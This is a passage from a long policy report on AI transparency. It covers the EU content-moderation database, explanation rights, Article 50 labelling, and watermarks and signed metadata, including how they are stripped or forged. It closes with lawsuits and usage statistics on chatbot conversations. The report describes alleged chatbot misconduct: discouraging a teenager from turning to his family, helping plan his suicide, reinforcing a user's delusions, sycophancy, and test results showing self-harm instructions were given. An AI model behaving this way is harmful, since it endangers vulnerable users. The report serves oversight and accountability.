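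Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok may be stricter or may host more content that breaks its rules, but X's records also look unreliable. X reported that all its decisions concerned illegal content, that it used no automation, and that almost everything it restricted was "synthetic media", a category for artificially created content. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) checked 353 million records from the database's first 100 days against the platforms' own reports and judged X's records the most inconsistent.

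In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) used a far larger dataset of 3.52 billion statements from major social media platforms over 20 months to examine how severe the restrictions were, when platforms called content illegal and how quickly they acted. They concluded that the database falls short of its three aims of making moderation transparent, letting outsiders scrutinise decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. In their view, the form, the guidelines and the means of accessing the data hinder these aims before anyone runs an analysis. If so, collecting more records of the same kind won't help much.

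### Vague categories and optional fields

Platforms have a lot of freedom in filling in the form. When Kaushal and colleagues examined it in January 2024, it had 33 fields. Eight were always compulsory, and another 11 were compulsory under certain conditions. Platforms left the optional link to the rule or law behind a decision empty 99.9% of the time.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) argues that the form is partly responsible for this vagueness, which critics usually blame on the platforms. The form's catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has subcategories for nudity and age-specific restrictions, which overlap with categories such as protection of minors. Breaking a platform's rule on violence also breaks its terms, so the platform can truthfully choose either category. A marketplace that suspends a seller for failing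 an identity check has no suitable category, because 14 of the 17 categories describe types of harmful or illegal content.

Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match the written rules of 31 services to the categories. The catch-all received 21.4% of the matches, more than any other category. This is weak evidence, since a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the model's matches in the specific categories. The overlap in the form itself is much stronger evidence.

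They also mistake the 99.8% figure, which describes the ground for the decision, for the share of statements in the catch-all category. Ground and category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its terms and still choose a specific category. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs's data, 28.5% of statements were about illegal or harmful speech. The catch-all is now the most common category on the Commission's page, but the page doesn't give its share.

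Ranucci and colleagues recommend making more fields compulsory, including a new one for the kind of rule the platform enforced. But the organisers of a workshop of 30 experts, described in Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), warned that fixed templates for DSA reports can encourage generic text and "cosmetic compliance". Google Shopping's standard paragraph supports this warning, because it was the answer to a compulsory question. A short list of clearly distinct options would probably work better than another free-text box.

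### Mismatches with the platforms' own reports

Large platforms also publish transparency reports with half-yearly totals. Since July 2025 these reports have had to follow a common template, and the Commission adjusted the database's categories to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' first reports in this format with 630 million statements from the same platforms. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative from July to December 2025 for breaches of their terms.

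| Platform | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Some of the gap may be lawful. Article 17 doesn't require a statement for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam, but platforms may count its removal in their reports. Platforms may also label the same action differently in the database and in their reports. Snapchat attributed about 1.76 million statements in the database to notices of illegal content, but only 2,961 actions in its report. Labelling can't explain the whole gap, though, because Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million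 statements in total.

The word "automated" causes similar trouble. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. YouTube's two counts of advertisement decisions differ by less than 2%, but the share reported as automated is much higher in one than in the other, which suggests that the definition is part of the problem. Suppose a moderator removes a photograph and software then removes 10,000 copies. One company could call those 10,000 decisions automated, while another could call them partly automated because a person made the first one. Their figures would then differ even though they had moderated the photograph in the same way.

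Platforms also submit statements at very different speeds, although the law requires them to submit "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs on the day of the decision. X took a median of 30.9 days, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days of the half-year.

Independent auditors can examine companies' internal records. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, analysed the first audits under the DSA, published in 2024. Of the 17 services assessed on their duty to submit statements, ten passed and five fell short. The auditors marked the other two, Facebook and Instagram, as "under investigation". Booking.com had failed to send some statements to either the users or the Commission. At Zalando, auditors found decisions whose transmission numbers did not appear in the database. An outsider couldn't have found those gaps, because the public data include only the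 statements that companies submitted.

X passed its audit on this point, even though its transparency report disclosed 19,828 automated actions and the database contained no automated decisions from X. Zornetta suggests that the auditor checked whether X submitted statements, not whether they were complete or accurate. She wants auditors to be required to compare the report with the database, which seems a modest request given that academics can do it with public files.

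### Why billions of rows can miss one wrongful removal

Suppose a charity posts a photograph that shows women how to check for breast cancer, and a filter removes it as nudity. The database row would say that software detected and removed an image for breaking the platform's terms, and the row for a pornographic image could be identical. A reader can't see the photograph, and no independent reviewer has recorded whether the removal was right. The form also has no field for the result of an appeal, so the row would stay the same if the platform later restored the post.

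The Commission had a good reason to leave out the content, which often contains personal data. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which graded 25 real statements on how well they preserve the basis of a decision, does not call the omission a defect in a database built for transparency at scale. But without the content, no one can calculate an error rate from the database, however many rows it has.

Bias is also hard to detect. If a platform removes 2,000 posts in Polish and 1,000 in Dutch, it may be treating Polish speakers unfairly, or they may post twice as much. The database has no totals for posts that stayed up, so readers can't tell which. It also often lacks the language of the post, because platforms don't have to report it. In the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com did, so the sample couldn't be used to compare languages on any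 social network.

Platforms don't file a statement for harmful posts they fail to remove. Their transparency reports must give the recall of their automated systems, which is the share of rule-breaking content that the systems catch. Measuring recall properly requires examining a sample of content that stayed up. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements and 0.0015 for other content. Taken literally, the second figure means that its systems miss more than 99% of violations by users. YouTube more likely calculated the two figures differently, but readers can't check this.

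Changes to the categories make trends hard to follow. In 2023 pornography had its own category, which held 8.8% of the statements that Drolsbach and Pröllochs collected. In the current form, adult sexual material is a subcategory of the catch-all. A researcher who counted only the main categories would see pornography disappear from the data, even if the platforms' moderation had not changed. Some platforms also used the form's terms in their own way. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Snapchat recorded notices from "Trusted Flaggers" before that official role existed in the EU, apparently because it had its own programme with the same name.

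A small sample that included the removed content would reveal more about wrongful removals than the whole database does. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen removals and found 20 mistakes, they could estimate the error rate at roughly 1% to 3%. They could draw the sample from the database but would need the platform to provide the posts. Such a study may now be possible because, as Verfassungsblog notes, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from large platforms since 29 October 2025. The study would also need a sample of posts that the platform left up.

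### What the database has revealed

The database has been much more useful for finding problems with whole platforms. Before it existed, outsiders could not have shown that X labelled nearly all its restricted content as synthetic media, or that LinkedIn's two sets of figures differ by a factor of more than 25. Kaushal and colleagues noticed that no social network had reported cutting off a user's payments, although researchers have long written about "demonetisation" on these services. This gives a regulator a specific question to ask, though it doesn't prove that a platform broke the law.

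*Trading nuance for scale?* takes a more favourable view of the scheme. It analyses 439 million statements from eight platforms and concludes that, despite its shortcomings, the database gives researchers and civil society a technically sophisticated way to observe platforms. That fairly describes what academics have done with it. But Albert finds in *What can the Digital Services Act do for you* that the DSA's tools in general are still not enough for journalists to uncover the full evidence behind platforms' practices.

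Regulators seem to have made little use of the data as evidence. When the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, it cited X's risk assessment, transparency report and answers to questions, but not the database. Its case against Meta, opened in April 2024, covers the duty to submit statements, among many other things, so a platform can face proceedings for what it leaves out of the database. But no public enforcement decision appears to rest on a wrongful removal or a pattern of bias found in the database.

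### What one affected person can contest

The charity is in a better position than any researcher, because it knows what it posted. It can complain to the platform, which can't leave the answer entirely to software, and then go to an independent dispute body or a court. Szczepanski (2026), in *DSA*, cites the Commission's figure that platforms have reversed nearly 50 million decisions since 2024 after users appealed. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* adds that dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. These figures don't measure how often platforms make mistakes, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. But users identified millions of doubtful decisions that nobody could have found from the database rows.

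A vague statement makes an appeal harder, because the user has to guess which part of a post broke which rule. It is unclear how often this happens, because the studies mostly examine the copies in the database, and a platform may tell the user more than it tells the Commission.

People affected by other automated decisions have rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

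A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that nearly always follows a hiring program's ranking.

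In 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles had actually been applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would expose trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

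The right to an explanation described in the opening section, Article 86 of the AI Act, also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. It doesn't include a right to have the decision reversed, so anyone seeking that would need another law, such as one against discrimination. People probably can't rely on Article 86 until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

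If the woman employer A rejected lived in the EU, she might use these rights to learn that the program had missed two years of her experience. She could then correct the error and ask for a new decision. She still wouldn't know that the program selected men at more than twice the rate of women, because an explanation of her own case contains nothing about the other applicants. A trade union or equality body could look for such a pattern by collecting explanations from many applicants, but they would first have to know they could ask for one.

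## Chatbot notices and marks on generated content

The right to an explanation is useful to people who already know that a system helped to decide their case, but often people don't know that AI is involved. They may take a chatbot for a person, or a generated video for a recording of a real event. Article 50 of the EU AI Act imposes two kinds of duty to address this. A company may have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, in which case the unit of disclosure is the interaction. It may also have to mark a picture, recording or text as generated, which makes the output the unit.

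A chatbot notice reaches only the person in the conversation, but a mark on generated content can stay with the file for years. Anyone with the right software can read the mark, including an investigator who had no part in making the file.

### Who owes what under Article 50

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI | It is obvious; lawful use against crime |
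| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Standard editing; minor changes; lawful use against crime |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into groups from their faces or other body data | Lawful use against crime |
| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that the content is generated or altered | Lawful use against crime; lighter duty for evident art, satire or fiction |
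| 50(4), text | Deployer | Disclose AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Human review plus editorial responsibility; lawful use against crime |

Paragraph 5 requires all this information to be clear and accessible, and to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. Paragraph 6 leaves other legal duties in place, so a provider that labels its content must still follow any rules on high-risk systems that apply to it. Under paragraph 7, the Commission encourages codes of practice on marking and labelling. If it finds a code inadequate, it can write binding rules instead.

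The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave extra time only for marking. According to the amended text from the Future of Life Institute, providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in paragraph 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms.

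Much depends on how authorities interpret the exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they give many examples. Under the guidelines, the subject of a deepfake need not be real if it could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented flood could count, while one of an elephant driving a car would not.

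Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Neither does a platform that only hosts it, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks. A damaging deepfake can therefore circulate unlabelled without anyone breaking paragraph 4, though the provider of the generator must still mark the file.

A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if someone reviews it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must cover the substance, including the facts, so a spelling check is not enough. This exception makes sense because readers mostly need to know who is responsible for an article, but it also means that a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

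The two invented offices show how little Article 50 covers when people don't interact directly with the AI. The tax office would not have to provide a notice or a label, because a clerk reviews the letters and sends them to taxpayers, and the office doesn't publish them. Residence applicants don't interact with the ranking system, which the European Commission would probably treat as decision support outside paragraph 1. Other parts of the Act may require the immigration office to tell applicants about the system, but Article 50 would not.

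### Telling people they are talking to a machine

For most chatbots, one prominent notice before the conversation starts is enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice and AI companions that people may become attached to. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or announcing that "Services on this website use AI".

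AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, must disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. Whom they are acting for is often more useful to the person dealing with the agent, who may need to know whom to hold to an agreement.

Providers can leave out the notice only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is a machine. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public does not. Police can use an undercover AI agent without a notice if the law authorises it, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public needs one.

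California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers only companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours during a conversation, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

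SB 243 also requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts in conversation, including referral to a crisis service, and to publish that procedure on their websites. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

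The referral count is more useful to a regulator than a notice, but it is reported without the number of users, so a high count may only mean that a chatbot has many users. The law also doesn't require operators to report how often the chatbot missed a user in danger, which is closer to what the families suing chatbot companies complain about.

### How signed metadata works and fails

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. An image generator that uses the standard writes a statement into the file, for example that AI created the picture. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the statement and hash with a secret key. Other software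 can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

As Mondaq notes, metadata can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads content. A screenshot also creates a new file without it. A picture with no C2PA data may therefore be a photograph, a generated image stripped of its metadata, or the work of a generator that never added any.

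People can also read too much into a valid signature, which proves who signed a statement but not that the statement is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken. Even a properly signed photograph can mislead, since a real photograph with a false caption would pass every check.

### Watermarks and visible labels

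A watermark is part of the content. In a picture, it can be a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people don't notice but a detector recognises. Unlike metadata, it can survive a screenshot.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, which is a word or part of one, a secret rule sorts its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favours the green ones. The detector knows the rule and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, it can calculate a score:

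z = (green tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ √(all tokens ÷ 4)

Suppose 140 of the 200 tokens in a text are green. The score is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same but the score is only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked texts would score at least that high. Short texts are therefore hard to mark reliably. Rewriting or translating a long text also weakens the mark because it replaces the tokens.

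Determined users can remove image watermarks as well. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and had an AI model restore them, which removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks made with a method that had resisted simpler attacks. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer may be able to switch off the watermarking code instead. An attacker may also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

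People can read visible labels without a detector, but they can also crop them out or misunderstand them. In 2024 Meta put the label "Made with AI" on some real photographs because editing software had recorded small AI edits in their metadata. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label was less misleading but less informative, since it could apply to both a photograph with a retouched sky and a fully generated image.

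### The code of practice

Because each technique fails in its own way, the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for providers to use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata.

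Marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also test them against deliberate removal and forgery. Software that detects signs of AI generation in unmarked content is optional, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

The code's rules on detection are its most useful part for investigators. Providers must give regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups free and unlimited access to their detectors, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users can charge some heavy users. Anyone who tests a file can download a signed result with the time and the file's hash, so a journalist could later prove which file they had tested. For now, a journalist may have to try one company's detector after another, but providers have until 2 February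 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example with a public signal in the file that indicates which detector to use.

Deployers can label deepfakes and published text with a free EU icon based on the letters "AI". They are encouraged, but not required, to say whether AI generated or modified the content. Meta's experience suggests that this detail should have been compulsory.

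Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have accepted it as a way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. Signatories to the rules for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes partnerships on Google's SynthID watermark with companies including OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia. These partnerships could reduce the number of separate detectors.

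The human rights group WITNESS (2026) had asked for stronger rules on privacy, openly available models and public reporting in an earlier draft. The final version requires providers to measure how often their detectors are wrong and to show authorities their documentation on request. It doesn't expressly require them to publish the error rates, so a journalist may not know how far to trust a detector's result.

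### Whether generators mark and platforms display

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) found in *Missing the Mark* that only 38% of 50 widely used image generators had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18% had adequate deepfake labelling. The study took place before Article 50's duties applied, so these generators were not breaking them. The results give a baseline for judging whether the law changes anything, and someone should now repeat the study.

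Platforms often fail to show people existing marks. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025), Indicator, a publication on digital deception, made 516 posts of generated images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The Washington Post then uploaded a single video from OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA data attached, to eight platforms. It reported in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) that only YouTube told users the video was not real, in a notice hidden in the description.

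One video is a very small test, and platforms may have improved since. But a count of visible labels can badly mislead: in Indicator's larger audit, an investigator who counted only labelled posts would have found about 155 of the 516. Better marking by generators won't necessarily lead to more labels on screen, because Article 50 puts no duty on platforms as hosts.

### What labels do to belief

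People can believe a label that says an AI wrote a message without finding the message less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved or how accurate participants thought the message was.

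News headlines gave a different result. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the label on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. It made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. The label may have mattered more for headlines because readers mostly have to take a headline on trust, while a policy argument gives them reasons they can judge for themselves.

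Even an explicit warning may not undo the effect of a deepfake video. In three experiments with 673 participants in total, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who read and believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

Labelling generated pictures may also lead people to trust unlabelled ones more, because they expect generated pictures to carry a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels made false claims with generated pictures less believable, as intended, but they also reduced belief in true claims with generated pictures. False claims with real photographs became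 more believable when other pictures had labels.

A 2020 study of fact-checking, *The Implied Truth Effect*, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

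A warning that a headline is false is much stronger than an AI label, so the numbers may not apply to AI labels. The risk is still serious for a scheme that misses many generated pictures, as platforms' labeling did in 2025. Signed metadata from cameras could serve the same purpose as the "verified" marks, but only if platforms display it and people don't treat a genuine photograph as proof that its caption is true.

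### What each duty is good for

An investigator can use a mark to trace content to the company whose system made it. Suppose an election authority collects 10,000 political videos and finds marks from three companies in 800 of them. It can ask those companies about the videos and report that at least 800 of them involved AI. The marks probably won't identify the people who made the videos. The European Commission says that marking concerns how content was made rather than who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

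The authority still wouldn't know how many of the 800 deceived anyone. A party's cartoonish attack advertisement and a fabricated confession could carry the same mark. Labelling a deepfake doesn't make it lawful or unlawful, and Bontcheva and colleagues write that disclosure isn't meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy. Marks also can't show how often a system causes harm, because the authority would need to know the number of harmful cases and the total number of videos the system produced, including those that lost their marks.

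A defender of Article 50 could answer that its purpose is to inform people, whether or not that changes what they believe. The European Commission refers to "the right to be informed" and connects the duties with personal autonomy and human dignity. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot has an interest in knowing that no human is listening, even if the advice is good and nobody comes to harm. On this view, it doesn't matter that labelled arguments persuade people as well as unlabelled ones, because the readers in that experiment knew where the argument came from and were free to agree with it.

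This argument is convincing for chatbot notices and visible labels, provided that people notice and understand them. Regulators should therefore probably test comprehension, which the code leaves largely to providers, with user studies optional. The argument is weaker for invisible marks, because most people will never put a picture through a detector. Those marks are justified mainly by what platforms, journalists and investigators do with them.

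## Conversation records: transcripts in court and usage reports from AI companies

A chatbot notice tells people that they are talking to AI, but it doesn't record what the chatbot then says. Some harms are visible only to someone who reads a lot of the conversation, because each answer can look acceptable while the conversation as a whole gets worse over weeks. AI companies hold most conversation records. Outsiders mostly see either a few transcripts, when a user or a family goes to court, or percentages that a company has calculated from a large sample.

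### The Raine transcripts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents then searched his devices, found his conversations with ChatGPT, and sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they write that OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever" without this search.

Adam's parents say he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his mental state by late autumn. They allege that the chatbot began to discourage him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also claim that by March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

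They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but the company never stopped a conversation. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Only 23 of the messages scored above 90% confidence, so a reviewer who saw them one at a time might have dismissed many of them, but the weekly count would have been much harder to dismiss.

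OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its lawyers told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI called the passages in the original complaint "selective" and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide.

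Both sides' counts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. California will require operators of companion chatbots to report how many crisis referrals they make. A history like this one could add many referrals to that total, but the total would show nothing else about the conversations. To judge the dispute, a court needs the messages in order. It also needs evidence from outside the chats, because a transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

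Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit of disclosure. The parents describe thousands of chats over several months, so only someone who could follow one person's use across chats would see the pattern they allege. OpenAI could do that at any time, but the parents could do it only because they had their son's devices.

People harmed by someone else's conversations are in a weaker position. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman who alleges that the chatbot encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her. She claims he sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She could collect the reports from the people who received them, but the chats were in his account.

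### What the model's documentation had covered

Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and described in a system card that August. The card raised the possibility that users would become emotionally reliant on the model. Some testers had used language that suggested a bond with it. OpenAI wrote that these cases seemed benign but that it needed to study the effects over longer periods. Readers could learn from the card that the risk existed, but not how the model behaved after months of use.

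The parents base another argument on the card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published four months after Adam's death. They say it suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, and that the model had a 100% success rate on requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in conversations with several turns, the rate fell to 73.5%. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. But an overseer who saw only the 100% rate would have had no reason to ask about long conversations.

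On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Developers can give overseers some view of this problem by publishing test results for long conversations in their system cards. But the test conversations are still much shorter than the chat history in this case, and they use prompts the developer thought of in advance.

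### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately but have the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

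The states mainly claim that OpenAI promoted its products as safe when they were harmful. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, reinforced delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. A few well-documented conversations may be enough to support a claim that OpenAI misled its customers, but they can't show how common the harm is.

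At least one state has used the Raine chats, which two parents found on their son's devices, as evidence in its own complaint, according to Sentinel Colorado. More transcripts may become evidence. Tech Justice Law and other lawyers had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California and added four in October, and the state's courts are handling many of them together. Lawyers with several clients can look for the same behaviour across their transcripts, which a single family can't do.

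OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. A few teenagers could still be using it very heavily. If 990 teenagers use a chatbot for 12 minutes a day and ten use it for 3.7 hours, the average for all 1,000 is about 14 minutes.

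Regulators can demand the figures behind an average. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena covers how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, and ChatGPT's "sycophancy", or tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The states could use the same power to ask how many teenagers spend more than three hours a day on ChatGPT and what happens in their conversations.

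### How Clio summarises conversations

A company can't publish its users' conversations, because they contain medical problems, business secrets and other private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI models to summarise the conversations instead.

Suppose someone asks Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for help with a letter about a late tax payment. A model first writes a short description of the request, without names or other private details. Clio then turns the description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the similar ones. A second model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, such as "write letters to tax authorities". Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model checks the remaining summaries and removes those that contain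 private information. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, and an analyst can see how large each group is.

To test the method, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final summaries. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of the system on artificial medical chats and showed that an outsider could make it leak private details.

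Anthropic's first published results came from a random sample of one million conversations on its free and individual paid plans. Web and mobile app development accounted for more than 10% of those conversations. The analysis left out business customers and everyone who used the model through other companies' software, so it would have missed both hypothetical government offices.

When Anthropic uses Clio for its own safety work, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. The public summaries omit the link between conversations and accounts that made this possible.

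Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't detect an isolated case of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that something never happens, or track what people do after they close the chat. If one person's conversations moved from homework to loneliness to thoughts of suicide, Clio would probably put them into separate groups, and the published summaries would not connect them.

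### Small percentages

Anthropic still uses the method, now called Anthropic Insights. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002% would be only about five, and the count could easily have been two or ten by chance.

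These figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people are involved. If 100 conversations out of a million are worrying, they could come from 100 people who each had one bad evening or from one person in a long crisis. The share is 0.01% either way, but the second case is much more like the one the Raines describe.

OpenAI's largest study of ordinary use has a similar limit. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. The researchers excluded users who had given their age as under 18, which was a sensible way to protect children's privacy but left out the users who matter most to the attorneys general.

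In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of distress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It reported both the share of users in a given week and the share of messages:

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

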